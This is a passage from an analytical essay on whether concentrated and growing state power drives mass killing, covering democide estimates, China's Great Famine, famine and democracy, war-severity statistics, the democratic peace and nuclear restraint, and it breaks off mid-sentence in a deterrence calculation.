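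Corrections of this size narrow the gap in killings between dictatorships and democracies but don't close it. The Holocaust alone killed about 6 million Jews, around three times Rummel's total for all democracies.

Rummel's definition is a bigger problem than his arithmetic. He first left out China's famine of 1959–61 because he thought Mao Zedong had not intended it, then changed his mind and added 38 million deaths. He also raised his estimate for colonial rule by 50 million. Together, these changes brought his world total to 262 million. The evidence for the colonial figure is thin, but the figure matters to the argument about concentrated power because some colonial powers had elected parliaments at home.

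King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where he needed parliament's support, but he controlled the Congo Free State personally from 1885 to 1908. His agents there took hostages and killed villagers to make others collect rubber. Nobody counted the dead, and estimates run from about a million to more than ten million. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used Leopold to illustrate selectorate theory because he treated the people whose support he needed so differently from those whose support he didn't. Racism also separated the two cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of needing people's support.

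Rummel acknowledged that democracies had killed many foreigners in wartime, including by bombing German and Japanese cities, but argued that officials did this in secret and so escaped the usual checks. This was true in some cases. The British government, for example, misled parliament about its bombing policy. But American newspapers reported the burning of Japanese cities, and in a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. Voters could have punished their government for the bombing, but most of them supported it, and the people being bombed could not vote.

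### Comparing countries already in crisis

Death totals alone don't distinguish the effect of weak checks on power from the effect of war. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay (2004) found that governments were much more likely to massacre civilians when fighting strong guerrilla movements with wide popular support. A fair test of the effect of weak checks therefore has to compare countries facing similar conflicts.

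Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them (28 per cent). Autocracies in such a crisis were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to turn to mass murder. Countries whose rulers held an ideology that excluded some group were about two and a half times as likely as others to do so. The other factors in her model were the scale of the upheaval, an earlier genocide, rule by an ethnic minority and little foreign trade.

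With all six factors, Harff classified 74 per cent of the crises correctly. Guessing "no genocide" every time would have been almost as accurate, at 72 per cent, but would have missed every genocide. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, tested the model on more than ten further years of data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. He also questioned two of her warning signs, earlier genocide and minority rule, but not autocracy.

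William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat studied massacres from 1820 to 1998 in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (2006). They found that massacres were less likely only at very high levels of democracy, and most likely in middle-income countries. When massacres did occur in the twentieth century, improvements in democracy were associated with fewer victims.

This evidence supports checks on power less strongly than Rummel claimed. A dictatorship that introduces flawed elections may be no safer for its people. The studies also provide little evidence about which checks matter. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* (Gates and Aydin, 2006) criticizes most research for simply dividing governments into democracies and autocracies, which hides the institutions that might restrain a ruler. Case histories are better for identifying those institutions, because historians can follow a bad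 decision and see who might have stopped it.

### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist guerrilla movement, captured Phnom Penh in April 1975. Pol Pot and a handful of colleagues then ruled Cambodia so secretively that they did not publicly admit the party's existence until 1977. They drove the capital's whole population into the countryside within days and abolished money, markets, courts and religious worship. In 1976 they demanded three tonnes of rice from every hectare, far more than farmers had grown before the war. Local officials who feared for their lives reported harvests that did not exist and sent the rice away, so the people who had grown it starved.

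Party members could not safely object. Guards from S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, killed at least 12,000 prisoners, many of them Khmer Rouge officials and soldiers. Rummel estimated that the regime killed over 31 per cent of Cambodians in less than four years. The historian Ben Kiernan's estimate is lower, about 1.7 million people or 21 per cent. The killing stopped only when a rival state, Vietnam, invaded and took the capital in January 1979.

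Cambodia fits the concentration claim far better than the amplification claim. The Khmer Rouge had little modern equipment, and executioners often used hoes and iron bars to save bullets. The regime relied instead on its control over food and movement. Cambodia had only about 8 million people, so the death toll could not have reached 10 million.

### China's famine of 1959–61

In China, which had about eighty times as many people as Cambodia, similar demands for impossible harvests led to the deadliest famine in history. Published estimates of the deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), and one widely used estimate is 30 million. The estimates differ so much because researchers have to judge how many deaths nobody registered and how many people would have died anyway. Even the lowest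 estimate meets the 10-million standard for a catastrophe.

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled food at every stage. Peasants worked on collective farms, delivered their grain to common stores and ate in communal kitchens. The government banned private trade and private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere, so in a bad year they depended on officials to notice that they were hungry and act.

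Officials had good reason to keep quiet. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, disliked what he heard and launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign, in which the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies. The next year he began the Great Leap Forward, a drive to raise farm and factory output rapidly. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, a 2025 working paper by Ning He and Wenbing Wu, compares about 1,400 counties. Where the party had purged more people, the remaining officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain from farmers, and more people died.

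The party might have purged more people in counties that were heading for trouble anyway. To rule this out, He and Wu compared otherwise similar counties that Communist forces happened to occupy at different times during the civil war of the 1940s. The counties occupied later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. Fear apparently changed how the same kind of officials behaved. The purges did not seem to replace cautious officials with fanatics, since the turnover of county party secretaries did not rise.

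Officials competed to announce record yields, which the party's newspaper celebrated. Their combined reports overstated the national grain harvest by 88 per cent in 1958 and by 59 per cent in 1959. The state based its demands on reported output, so officials who had exaggerated their harvests had to deliver more grain. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 per cent while the harvest fell by 13 per cent. When the extra grain did not appear, officials accused farmers of hiding it, ransacked their homes and refused them rations.

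Mao's ignorance was an example of the dictator's dilemma, but it does not fully explain the famine. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed Peng and began a new purge of people with similar views. The worst months of the famine came the following spring.

Ambition may also have played a part, but a 2011 study of its effect is no longer safe to rely on. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (James Kung and Shuo Chen, 2011) compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members and had more to gain from promotion. It reported that the alternates took more grain, and that rank explained about 17 per cent of the excess deaths. The journal that published it, the *American Political Science Review* (2023), later warned that possible errors made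 its core findings "unreliable", and the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method, comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, and found a gap three times as large as the average one. Independent researchers would need to confirm the 2014 result before anyone could say how much ambition mattered.

### Why the productive regions starved

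Heavy quotas alone do not fully explain the famine. Meng and colleagues calculated that in 1959, after the state had taken its grain, the countryside kept enough for 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that preventing mass deaths required 804 calories, averaged over all ages, and that heavy work and healthy growth required 1,871. Farmers' share fell below subsistence, according to He and Wu. That may be true of many counties even if the average was well above subsistence, in which case the famine depended on how food was distributed among counties.

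During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, although in normal years death rates had no clear connection with grain production per person.

False harvest figures could have created this pattern, so Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the result in 511 counties by counting the people born in each year who were still alive in the 1990 census. Counties with better natural conditions for grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years.

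Their explanation lies in how the state set its quotas. It fixed them in advance from past harvests and aimed to leave farmers enough to keep working. Let E be the harvest per person that planners expect, N the amount each person needs, and A the actual harvest. The quota is E − N, so the food that remains is

A − (E − N) = N − (E − A).

How much people have to eat therefore depends on how far the harvest falls short of the plan. If bad weather cuts every harvest by the same percentage, the shortfall is largest where the expected harvest was largest. In the invented example below, each person needs 180 kilograms of grain a year and both harvests fall by a fifth.

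| Kilograms per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 120 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 160 |
| Food left to eat | 120 | 140 |

The productive region grows 50% more than the poor one but ends up with less to eat. Yet if the two regions have equal populations, they grow an average of 200 kilograms per person, which would feed everyone if somebody changed the quotas in time.

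Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid grain quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They blame the rigidity partly on political tensions and partly on an administration too weak to respond quickly to a bad harvest. Millions of people could therefore die without anyone in Beijing wanting them to. But a weaker government could not have taken so much grain from some 500 million peasants.

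The government could also have acted sooner. It began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves. At 804 calories a day, that much would keep more than 350 million people alive for a year.

China's later history suggests that one-party rule alone did not cause the famine. The party kept its monopoly on power, but it allowed households to store and cook their own food again and cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. China has had no famine since. A dictatorship can therefore correct itself, though this one did so only after at least 16.5 million people had died. In early 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a meeting of about 7,000 officials that the disaster was more man-made than natural. He later lost his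 post in another of Mao's purges and died in custody.

### Elections, newspapers and hunger

The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracy prevents this kind of delay, and claimed that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it risk losing the next election. Preventing a famine is also fairly cheap, because most famines threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can give those people paid work so that they can buy food. During a severe drought in the early 1970s, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed millions of people on public works, and there was no large famine.

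Amartya Sen's claim that no functioning democracy has had a famine would be impossible to refute if its defenders used the word "functioning" to exclude every democracy that had one. Sudan elected a government in 1986, and two years later a famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south, where the army and its allied militias were fighting rebels. The war had prevented voting in much of the south, so politicians in the capital had little to fear at the next election from the people who were starving. The case is a possible counterexample to Sen's claim, but it fits his reasoning that governments prevent famines when they have to answer to voters.

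The Bengal famine of 1943 killed between 2 and 3 million people. Britain, which ruled India, was a democracy, but Indians had no vote in British elections. Amartya Sen found that the rice supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and he argued that wartime inflation had put food beyond the reach of rural labourers. Some historians think the shortage was worse. On either account, imports would have saved lives, and the War Cabinet in London repeatedly refused or cut back requests for ships to carry grain.

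A partly free press did eventually help. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the dying despite official attempts to play down the famine. That autumn, months into the famine, a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, brought in the army to distribute relief.

Sen never claimed that elections lower death rates in ordinary years. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), which he wrote with Jean Drèze, compared India with China in the mid-1980s, when the yearly death rate was about 12 per thousand in India and 7 in China. In India's population of about 780 million, that difference comes to 3.9 million deaths a year. On those figures, India had about as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in its famine, for which the book used an estimate of about 30 million.

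The comparison sets a high standard for India, because China's health record was unusually good for a poor country. The Indian state of Kerala also had elected governments, and its death rate was much closer to China's, so democracy does not seem to have been the obstacle. But democracy did not solve the problem either, because a village that has never had a clinic usually doesn't make the news the way a famine does.

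### Killing where no government is in control

In October 2025 a paramilitary force captured El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region, after a siege of about eighteen months, and massacred civilians there. Uppsala University's *UCDP*, a summary of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's figures, gives about 76,500 deaths worldwide in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised armed group. This was the highest total since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, mainly because of the killings in El Fasher. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the 2024 figure at 14,200 and adds that a record number of governments and armed groups committed one-sided violence in 2025.

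Sudan's government could not protect El Fasher, and a stronger state, even a harsh one, might have saved many lives there. The wars in the Democratic Republic of Congo support the same point, because no single ruler controlled enough of the country to be responsible for all the deaths. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the wars caused 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Some researchers think the true number is much lower.

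Even so, dictatorship helped create the force that took El Fasher. Its core is the Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of militias that the dictator Omar al-Bashir armed against rebels in Darfur from 2003. He later built them up to protect himself from his own army. The Rapid Support Forces joined the generals in removing him in 2019 and went to war with them in 2023. Once the force held the city, its commanders had concentrated power over a small area, and nobody could stop them from killing the people trapped inside.

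Armed groups like this usually cannot reach as many people as a government can. Even on the lowest estimate, China's famine killed about 105,000 people in an average week, more than one-sided violence killed worldwide in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because the Uppsala figure for 2025 leaves out deaths from hunger. In Harff's study, 91 of 126 crises did not lead to genocide or political mass murder, so disorder alone is not enough to explain killing on that scale.

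Rummel was right that governments under strong checks have rarely killed or starved large numbers of their own voters, but such governments have done both to people who could not vote them out. The statistical studies give little reason to think weak checks protect anyone. Checks also require a functioning state, because no court or election could have restrained the men who took El Fasher.

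## Whether greater power has made war worse

Khmer Rouge executioners used hoes, and China's famine depended more on control of grain than on any machine. War is a better test of the amplification claim, that greater power makes harm larger, because armies have gained more from new technology than almost any other institution. In 1800 an infantryman could fire about three shots a minute, and by 1945 one bomber crew could destroy a city.

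### Four ways to measure war

People who disagree about whether war is getting worse are often using different measures, and one measure can rise while another falls. Some people count wars, some count deaths, some divide deaths by the world's population, and some try to estimate the chance that a war becomes enormous.

The number of armed conflicts has been high in recent years. Uppsala University counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. These are conflicts with a government on at least one side and at least 25 battle deaths in the year. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also the most since 1946. Thirteen each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992.

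Organised violence of all kinds, including massacres of civilians such as the one in El Fasher, killed about 244,600 people in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of these deaths. Rustad, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same data but gives a total of more than 255,000, and she doesn't explain the difference in the summary of her paper. The two sources' figures for deaths from one-sided violence and from fighting between non-state groups match, so the extra 10,000 must come from state-based conflicts, unless the higher total is a mistake. That is possible, because DW's news report on her paper, *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026), gives about 245,000.

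The 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025 come to roughly 3 per 100,000 in a world of about 8.2 billion people. The yearly rate was far higher in the world wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) puts deaths in the Second World War at about 73 million out of 2.3 billion people, or about 530 per 100,000 a year over six years. Its figures for the First World War come to about 200 per 100,000 a year. At its average rate, the Second World War killed as many people in just over a week as organised violence did in 2025. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the 73 million include many people who died of hunger and disease, whom Uppsala's count leaves out.

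Death tolls are a poor guide to the chance of an enormous war. The Cuban Missile Crisis killed almost nobody, but it made 1962 one of the most dangerous years in history.

### States that keep the peace

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run, though unevenly. He gives several causes, including trade, wider sympathy for strangers, and strong states. Like Hobbes, he thinks strong states make people safer from one another. If two families quarrel over land and no court can settle it, each has a reason to attack first, and a reason to avenge every insult so that nobody takes it for an easy target. A government that punishes whoever attacks removes both reasons.

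If Pinker is right, giving governments more power has reduced killing, which counts against both claims at issue. His evidence includes skeletons from prehistoric sites, where on average about 15 per cent of people had died violently. He estimated that wars, genocides and man-made famines together caused about 3 per cent of deaths in the twentieth century. Homicide also fell as European states grew stronger. In England, the rate dropped from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century.

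The anthropologist Brian Ferguson (2013) objected that Pinker had picked unusually violent prehistoric sites. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) argued that small groups lose a larger share of their people in war simply because they are small. A village of 100 that loses five men in a raid has lost 5 per cent of its population, while a country of 100 million could hardly bring 5 million people to a battlefield.

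The homicide figures are more reliable because they come partly from court and coroners' records, and they are good evidence that states reduce violence among the people they govern. They don't show that states reduce wars with one another. No court can punish a government that attacks its neighbour, so two rival states are in much the same position as the two families. For wars between states, Pinker relies mostly on the decline since 1945, which is the part of his argument that statisticians have disputed most.

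### Why the largest wars dominate

The death tolls of wars vary far more than most everyday quantities, such as adult height. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed more than 16 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because rare, extreme events account for much of the total.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, discovered this pattern in the 1940s. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested it with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, and again Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that it held for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Among these wars, the probability that a war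 kills exactly x soldiers is proportional to x^−1.53. To get the probability that it kills *at least* x, one adds up the probabilities of all the larger wars, which lowers the exponent by one:

P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^−0.53.

Multiplying x by ten multiplies this probability by 10^−0.53, or about 0.30, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30 per cent as common. Out of 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 should kill at least 100,000, about 9 at least a million, and 2 or 3 at least 10 million.

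Wars that are ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, so in total they kill about three times as many people as the smaller ones. Most of the danger comes from very rare wars, and anyone who judges it by a few quiet decades will probably underestimate it. Cirillo and Taleb, who studied 565 wars and mass killings since the first century AD, estimated that the true average death toll of large conflicts is about twice the average in the historical record.

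Clauset illustrates the problem by imagining that Americans' heights followed a similar distribution, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring Americans one by one would meet long runs of tiny people and might easily conclude that Americans were shrinking.

### How long the peace would have to last

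The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb think this is weak evidence about the future, because conflicts that killed at least 5 million people have come 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of going 70 years without one is e^(−70/93), or about 47 per cent, so a gap that long would not be surprising.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar calculation in *Only the Dead* (2019). The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports his finding that about two wars per century engulfed the whole international system over the past five centuries, which is a chance of 2 per cent a year. If that rate has not changed, the chance of n years without such a war is 0.98^n, or 24 per cent for 70 years and 19 per cent for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. It falls below 5 per cent, the level at which researchers usually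 start to doubt that a result is luck, only after about 150 years.

In computer simulations, Clauset kept the dates on which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record, so that one period could be more peaceful than another only by chance. He then counted large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. In the real record, a large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. In the simulations, a stretch of peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one appeared 62 per cent of the time. Clauset estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a significant change, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

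Pinker got a very different answer. He used all wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 as his baseline, and put the chance of 65 years with only one such war, in Korea, at about one in a thousand. He and Braumoeller could both be right, because great powers used to fight one another often, but wars involving the whole international system were always rare. The years since 1945 are therefore good evidence that great powers have become less willing to fight one another, but weak evidence that another world war has become less likely.

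Even the first change may be older than 1945. Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, points out that the three longest periods of peace between the great powers all came after 1815, and that two of them ended before anyone had nuclear weapons, the second in 1914.

### Signs of a change around 1950

A test that finds no change may be too weak to detect one. Clauset accepts this and claims only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. He says it would take a long time to detect a change because there are so few large wars.

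Other statisticians have looked for when the pattern of war deaths most probably changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, identified 1950 as the most likely year, and Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. The date is still uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1939 and 1965 as likely candidates alongside 1950.

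Much of this research relied on the Correlates of War project's list of wars, which made the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For that period, the list counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides. It includes no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses a newer list called Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, regardless of recognition. The table combines several of the paper's figures.

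| | 1800–1899 | 1900–1950 | 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars begun per year | about 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Wars that killed over 100,000 soldiers in battle | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Average gap between such wars | 33 years | 7 years | 15 years |

Wars have become much rarer. At the average rate for 1800–1950, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. Spagat and colleagues put the probability of so few by chance at less than one in 10,000. But wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers were about twice as frequent after 1950 as in the nineteenth century. Battle deaths per year were also almost one and a half times as high, although they had fallen by more than half per head of world population. The table includes only 14 wars that large, so their higher rate after 1950 could easily be due to chance. Spagat and colleagues find the evidence ambiguous for the largest wars.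 They calculate that even among wars of above-median size, their test would miss a real fall of 30 per cent more than half the time.

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure total deaths or deaths per head. Clauset argues that dividing by world population makes no sense as a theory of war, because it implies that more people in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. Braumoeller adds that the rate can fall just because population is growing quickly. Spagat and colleagues compare war with murder, where researchers find both the total and the rate useful. The rate is needed to estimate how likely an ordinary person is to die in war, but the threshold for a catastrophe is a number of deaths, and 10 million deaths would be just as terrible if the world's population were larger.

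Counts of battle deaths also leave out some of the lives that growing power has saved. Until the Second World War, disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did. Better medicine now also saves many of the wounded, and the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that this, rather than less fighting, explains part of the decline in battle deaths.

Braumoeller therefore looked at how often governments use force at all, including missile strikes and skirmishes. The total rose after the First World War, but so did the number of countries. When he divided the total by the number of pairs of states that might plausibly fight each other, he found essentially no change in 200 years. In a review for PRIO, Spagat found this part of Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* fairly convincing but called its argument that wars have not changed in size "weak and confused".

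### How a war becomes enormous

A war could become enormous because it starts with very heavy fighting, lasts a long time, or intensifies. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using yearly death estimates for wars between 1946 and 2008. A war's length explained little about how deadly it became. Ethiopia's war with one rebel movement had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while China's civil war killed over a million in its last four years.

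The biggest wars had escalated. Clauset and colleagues model escalation by multiplying each year's deaths by a factor λ (lambda) to get the next year's. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and λ stays at 1, it kills 5,000 in five years. If λ is 3 every year, it kills 121,000. In the real data λ varied enormously, and deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold in a year as to fall to a tenth. Without escalation, their model could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

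Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The finding for wars between states is less secure, because only 18 of them lasted long enough to measure. If it holds, the rise from two interstate conflicts to eight is more worrying than their current death tolls suggest, because a government that starts a small war cannot know how large it will become. *The Decline of Conventional War* (Spagat, 2023) quotes Braumoeller's view that a war deadlier than both world wars was "not at all unlikely" in his readers' lifetime.

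### Whether democracies fight less

If the concentration claim is right, governments under weak checks should start more wars. Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. Some of them suspect that it has a cause other than democracy, such as wealth, trade or a shared alliance with the United States.

Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that a hidden cause of this kind would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries to explain away the whole pattern. In the 1950s, statisticians used similar reasoning to calculate that a hidden cause of lung cancer would have to be about nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to account for the link between smoking and the disease. By that standard, the evidence for the democratic peace is about five times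 as robust as the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer.

This makes it hard to believe that wealth or trade alone explains the peace. But the calculation cannot show which feature of democracies keeps the peace. Peace may also help produce democracy, because countries with dangerous neighbours often give more power to their rulers and generals.

Selectorate theory offers one explanation. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argued in 1999 that a leader who depends on millions of supporters cannot pay them all off after losing a war, so he avoids wars he might lose and puts more resources into the ones he fights. Two such leaders each expect a hard fight and would rather bargain. A weak dictatorship or an unprotected kingdom is a much more tempting target, which fits the colonial conquests of parliamentary governments and the wars that democracies have fought since 1945 in Vietnam, Iraq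 and elsewhere.

The closest thing to a recent exception was the fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil in 1999, when both countries had elected governments. Pakistan's generals planned the operation. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said they had not informed him, though the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, disputed this. If Sharif was telling the truth, the election did little to restrain the generals.

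### Dictators who answer to nobody

Comparing democracies with dictatorships hides large differences among dictatorships. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted them by whether anyone inside the regime could punish the leader and by whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. She then compared how often each kind of government started military disputes with other countries, from threats of force to full wars.

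Dictatorships in which civilian insiders could remove the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas and personalist regimes started more disputes. Weeks argues that civilian insiders, like voters, dislike suffering the consequences of a failed war, while officers are more likely to see force as useful. In a personalist regime, nobody can punish the ruler for a war that goes badly. She also thinks that the men who win sole power tend to be unusually ready to use violence, which is close to Acton's idea about who rises to power.

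Nikita Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein illustrate the difference. Khrushchev backed down over Cuba in 1962, and two years later his colleagues removed him, partly because of the risk he had taken there. Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 and fought for eight years without winning, in a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. He then invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost within months, and stayed in power for another twelve years.

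The deadliest war of 2025 also began with a ruler few people could contradict. Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his security council and asked each member to support recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When the head of foreign intelligence hesitated, Putin kept telling him to speak plainly until he gave the expected answer. Russian forces then advanced on Kyiv as though they expected little resistance.

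Weeks's results support the concentration claim more precisely than the democratic peace does, because they suggest that a check can work without elections. But they are correlations, and the same violent career may give a man both sole power and a preference for using force. In that case, making him answer to a committee might change less than the results suggest. Dangerous neighbours may also make both strongmen and wars more likely. Most military disputes kill few people or none, so a ruler who starts more of them does not necessarily cause more deaths.

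The First World War is a reason not to blame personal rule for every enormous war. No personal dictator like Saddam started it. The emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had great power over whether to go to war, but they worked through ministers and generals who often pushed them towards it. Britain and France, which had elected parliaments, then fought for more than four years with the support of most of their people.

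### Larger wars or fewer

Popular support can make a war larger. In August 1793 the French revolutionary government declared that the whole nation was at the service of its armies, and it soon had several hundred thousand men in the field. Other states copied the policy. Lars-Erik Cederman, Camber Warren and Didier Sornette (2011) studied wars between major powers over five centuries and found that they became much more severe after the French Revolution. The extra power came from nationalism and from governments able to raise taxes and to conscript and feed enormous armies, rather than from muskets, which had changed little. Railways and factories later let governments move and equip armies on the scale of 1914.

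This is the best evidence in the history of war for the amplification claim, but the evidence is weaker over a longer period. The figures Cirillo and Taleb collected suggest that the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, in the third century, killed 19 per cent of the world's population, and that the An Lushan rebellion, in the eighth, killed over 5 per cent. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent. The ancient figures are very uncertain. The An Lushan figure relies on a tax census that may have missed many survivors because the officials who counted them had gone, and the true number could be a tenth as large. The Three Kingdoms figure combines decades of separate wars. Even so, these figures make it difficult to argue that the share of humanity killed in war has risen steadily as weapons improved.

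Clauset's results on wars between states since 1823 raise a similar difficulty. He detected no change in how often these wars begin or how large they become, even though world population has grown about sixfold and weapons have gone from muskets to missiles. He calls this "a profound mystery". One possible explanation is that greater power made wars deadlier but also made governments more reluctant to start them.

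The Korean War fits this explanation. North Korea tried to conquer the South, then American-led forces tried to conquer the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. Spagat and colleagues argue that the United States and the Soviet Union learned from the war to compete without trying to overturn each other's position by force. Fear of nuclear war probably strengthened the lesson, although the long periods of peace that Gat identifies before 1914 suggest that it was not the only reason for restraint.

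If fear of nuclear weapons has kept the great powers from fighting, greater power has so far prevented deaths in war. It has also removed a limit on how many people a war could kill. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia, but people now have the means to kill everyone. Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War. He bases this on past wars, in only one of which one side used nuclear weapons, in the last days of that war.

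## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine now have them and some of those nine have lost wars. This is probably the best evidence that people can hold enormous power without using it. If governments have held back because they fear retaliation, they should continue to do so while that fear lasts, but if they have mostly been lucky, the past 81 years are a poor guide to the future.

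### The American monopoly, 1945–49

Only the United States had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Bertrand Russell had hoped in 1924 that one country would dominate the world and turn its rule into a world government. During this monopoly, he argued that the Americans should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

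In June 1946, President Harry Truman's government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was running.

The monopoly also gave Truman less power than it might seem. The historian David Alan Rosenberg (1979) found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. All were in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. American voters also wanted their soldiers home, and the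 armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union.

Truman insisted that only he could decide to use atomic bombs. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody use another one without his express authority. According to a cabinet member's diary, he said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, military leaders asked him to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. He refused, saying the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

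The American nuclear monopoly did not amount to concentrated power over the world, because the Soviet army could resist the United States. A harder test of American restraint came in 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. A surprise attack would have been less risky for the Americans then than it ever was again. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace. The government disowned his speech, and the air force suspended a general who had claimed he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman's restraint counts against the idea that any government with such an advantage will use it. But he answered to voters, Congress and allies, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with the same advantage.

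### Deterrence

Once both sides had enough weapons, each could expect the other to strike back. A country can strike back only if some of its weapons survive a first strike, so governments hide them in submarines and move them around on trucks. The research organisation Rethink Priorities judged in a 2019 analysis, *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, that both countries had enough well-hidden weapons to strike back.

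The threat does not have to be certain. Suppose a leader values victory at 1 and the loss of his own cities at −100, and let p be the chance that the other side retaliates. A first strike is better than doing nothing only if

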